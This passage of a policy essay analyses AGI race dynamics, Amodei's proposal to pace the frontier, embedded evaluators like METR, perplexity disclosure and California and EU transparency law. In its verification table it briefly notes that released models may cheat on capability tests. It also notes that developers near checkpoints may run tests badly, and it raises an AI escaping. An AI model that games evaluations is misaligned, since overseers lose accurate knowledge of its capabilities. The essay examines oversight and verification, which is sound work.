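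The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can tell when a project is getting too close to AGI. A rival that can't tell might attack too early, or not at all. Estimates of German and Soviet progress toward the bomb were wrong by years, and an AI project is harder to observe than a uranium plant because its most important results are inside a computer. Bombing an American data center would also risk a nuclear war, so China might not do it even if it had good information. But it might well attempt cyberattacks, which are cheaper and easier to deny.

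A threatened rival could also speed up, as followers with a real chance of winning do in the race models that include luck. Talk of permanent dominance makes this more likely because it makes the rival think it has more to lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief, common among American policymakers, that the first country to reach AGI wins.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own aim. People want to win because they think superintelligence would give a state decisive military power. But the more power it would give, the greater the risk that the race provokes a war, that the winner loses control of what it has built, or that whoever does control it overpowers the winner's own democracy.

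Suppose two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If racing alone were worth 4 points instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman think the first version is more realistic because winning a race is so dangerous.

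Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion, partly by questioning whether the winner could dominate the losers, who may have nuclear weapons and may build AGI soon afterwards. They also expect a race to leave safety researchers too little time for their work to succeed. They prefer international cooperation, possibly supported by carefully designed deterrence, which they think would provide most of the benefits at much lower risk.

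Supporters of a wider lead can reasonably reply that restraint doesn't help if the other side only pretends to reciprocate. They can also argue that a lead makes negotiation possible. According to Axios, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol and that this was possible only because America was ahead.

He is partly right, because a lead protects against cheating. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries agree to stop. If China secretly continues at its usual pace and inspectors notice after three months, China will still be five months behind, and the United States can resume. If inspectors take a year to notice, China will be four months ahead by then. The lead protects the United States only if it is longer than the time it takes to detect cheating, so faster detection gives the same protection as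 a longer lead and is much less likely to provoke anyone.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

The same comparison applies to companies, but they have far less time. If OpenAI is seven weeks ahead of Anthropic and both agree to slow down, inspectors have to detect any cheating within seven weeks. Companies that are exactly tied would have to monitor each other almost continuously.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, much as regulators place examiners inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants to slow progress without stopping it. He thinks even an extra year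 or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well.

A company could implement the first step on its own. Anthropic promised to do so, and OpenAI later made the same promise. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He also suggests capability checkpoints, at which a developer would have to prove certain safety properties before going further.

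A checkpoint depends on what a model can do, so nobody has to decide whether a lead is significant, as they would with a promise that depends on who is ahead. But somebody still has to measure the model's abilities honestly, and a company close to a checkpoint has a reason to run its tests badly.

### What rivals need to know, and who can check

For a slowdown to last, each company needs to know what the others' best models can do (including unreleased ones), whether those companies have really slowed down, and whether their safety claims are true. Outsiders can already check some of this.

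| What rivals need to know | Who can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What released models can do | Anyone with access | Models may cheat, and scores depend on the software around them |
| What unreleased models can do | Evaluators whom the developer admits | The developer sets the terms of access |
| How much compute a project has | Analysts with satellite images, company filings and power data | They can't see what the chips are doing |
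| How good its training methods are | Mostly its own staff | These are the secrets that rivals most want |

Six METR employees began work inside Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. This is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test, which required OpenAI to approve the published account. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

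Anthropic generally doesn't show evaluators the design of its models, and it also withholds customer data and legal advice. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies, and even METR's other staff can't see the evaluation team's work. These precautions are sensible, but they make it difficult to compare companies. The evaluators can check whether Anthropic's claims about itself are true, but under these arrangements they can't tell OpenAI how far ahead Anthropic is.

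Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Even so, few people are involved. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that big banks get teams of resident examiners. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised.

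OpenAI has suggested a measure that wouldn't require site visits. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models in pre-training had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A loss of 2.20 gives a perplexity of 9.0, and a loss of 2.05 gives 7.8. If every company published this number, they could agree to limit how fast it falls.

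Perplexity depends on which text the developer uses and how it divides that text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Perplexity also leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable, as GPT-5 showed.

### What the law already requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Every three months by default, they must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state can keep those summaries confidential, so rivals and the public don't see them.

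In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 operations of training compute, or after they learn that it will. This threshold is about a sixtieth of the compute in the earlier example of a training run on 100,000 chips, so it identifies large models but not which one is best. The Commission can also request documents and evaluate models itself, so it is one of the few bodies that could compare companies without their permission.

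Neither law requires a developer to disclose how far ahead it is, or to slow down when a rival is close. Parts of the companies' voluntary rules go further. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's equivalent document contains no binding rules on internal use.

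Even the voluntary reports may be too slow for a close race. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, while a project has typically held the lead for seven weeks. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. That is fast enough to be useful if Anthropic decides promptly.

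### What has happened since September

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel would help if an AI escaped and each government had to convince the other that it wasn't an attack, but neither country would learn from it what the other's best model can do. Amodei welcomed the agreement. A deal to slow down, however, would need a kind of inspection that neither government has accepted.

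In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that month, leading American companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

At the end of November, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, limit AI that improves itself, and control the pace of the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Such a law would let companies slow down without trusting one another, though it wouldn't bind China.

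Anthropic also took some steps alone. It moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, and postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In a race to AGI, delaying training sets a company back more than pausing releases, because the company can keep using and improving a model it hasn't released.

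Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial when American developers are often only a few months apart. The delay would reduce an evenly matched company's chance of being first from 50% to about 43%, by the formula above. If OpenAI also delayed by six weeks, the two companies would be level again, and both would have six more weeks to work on safety.
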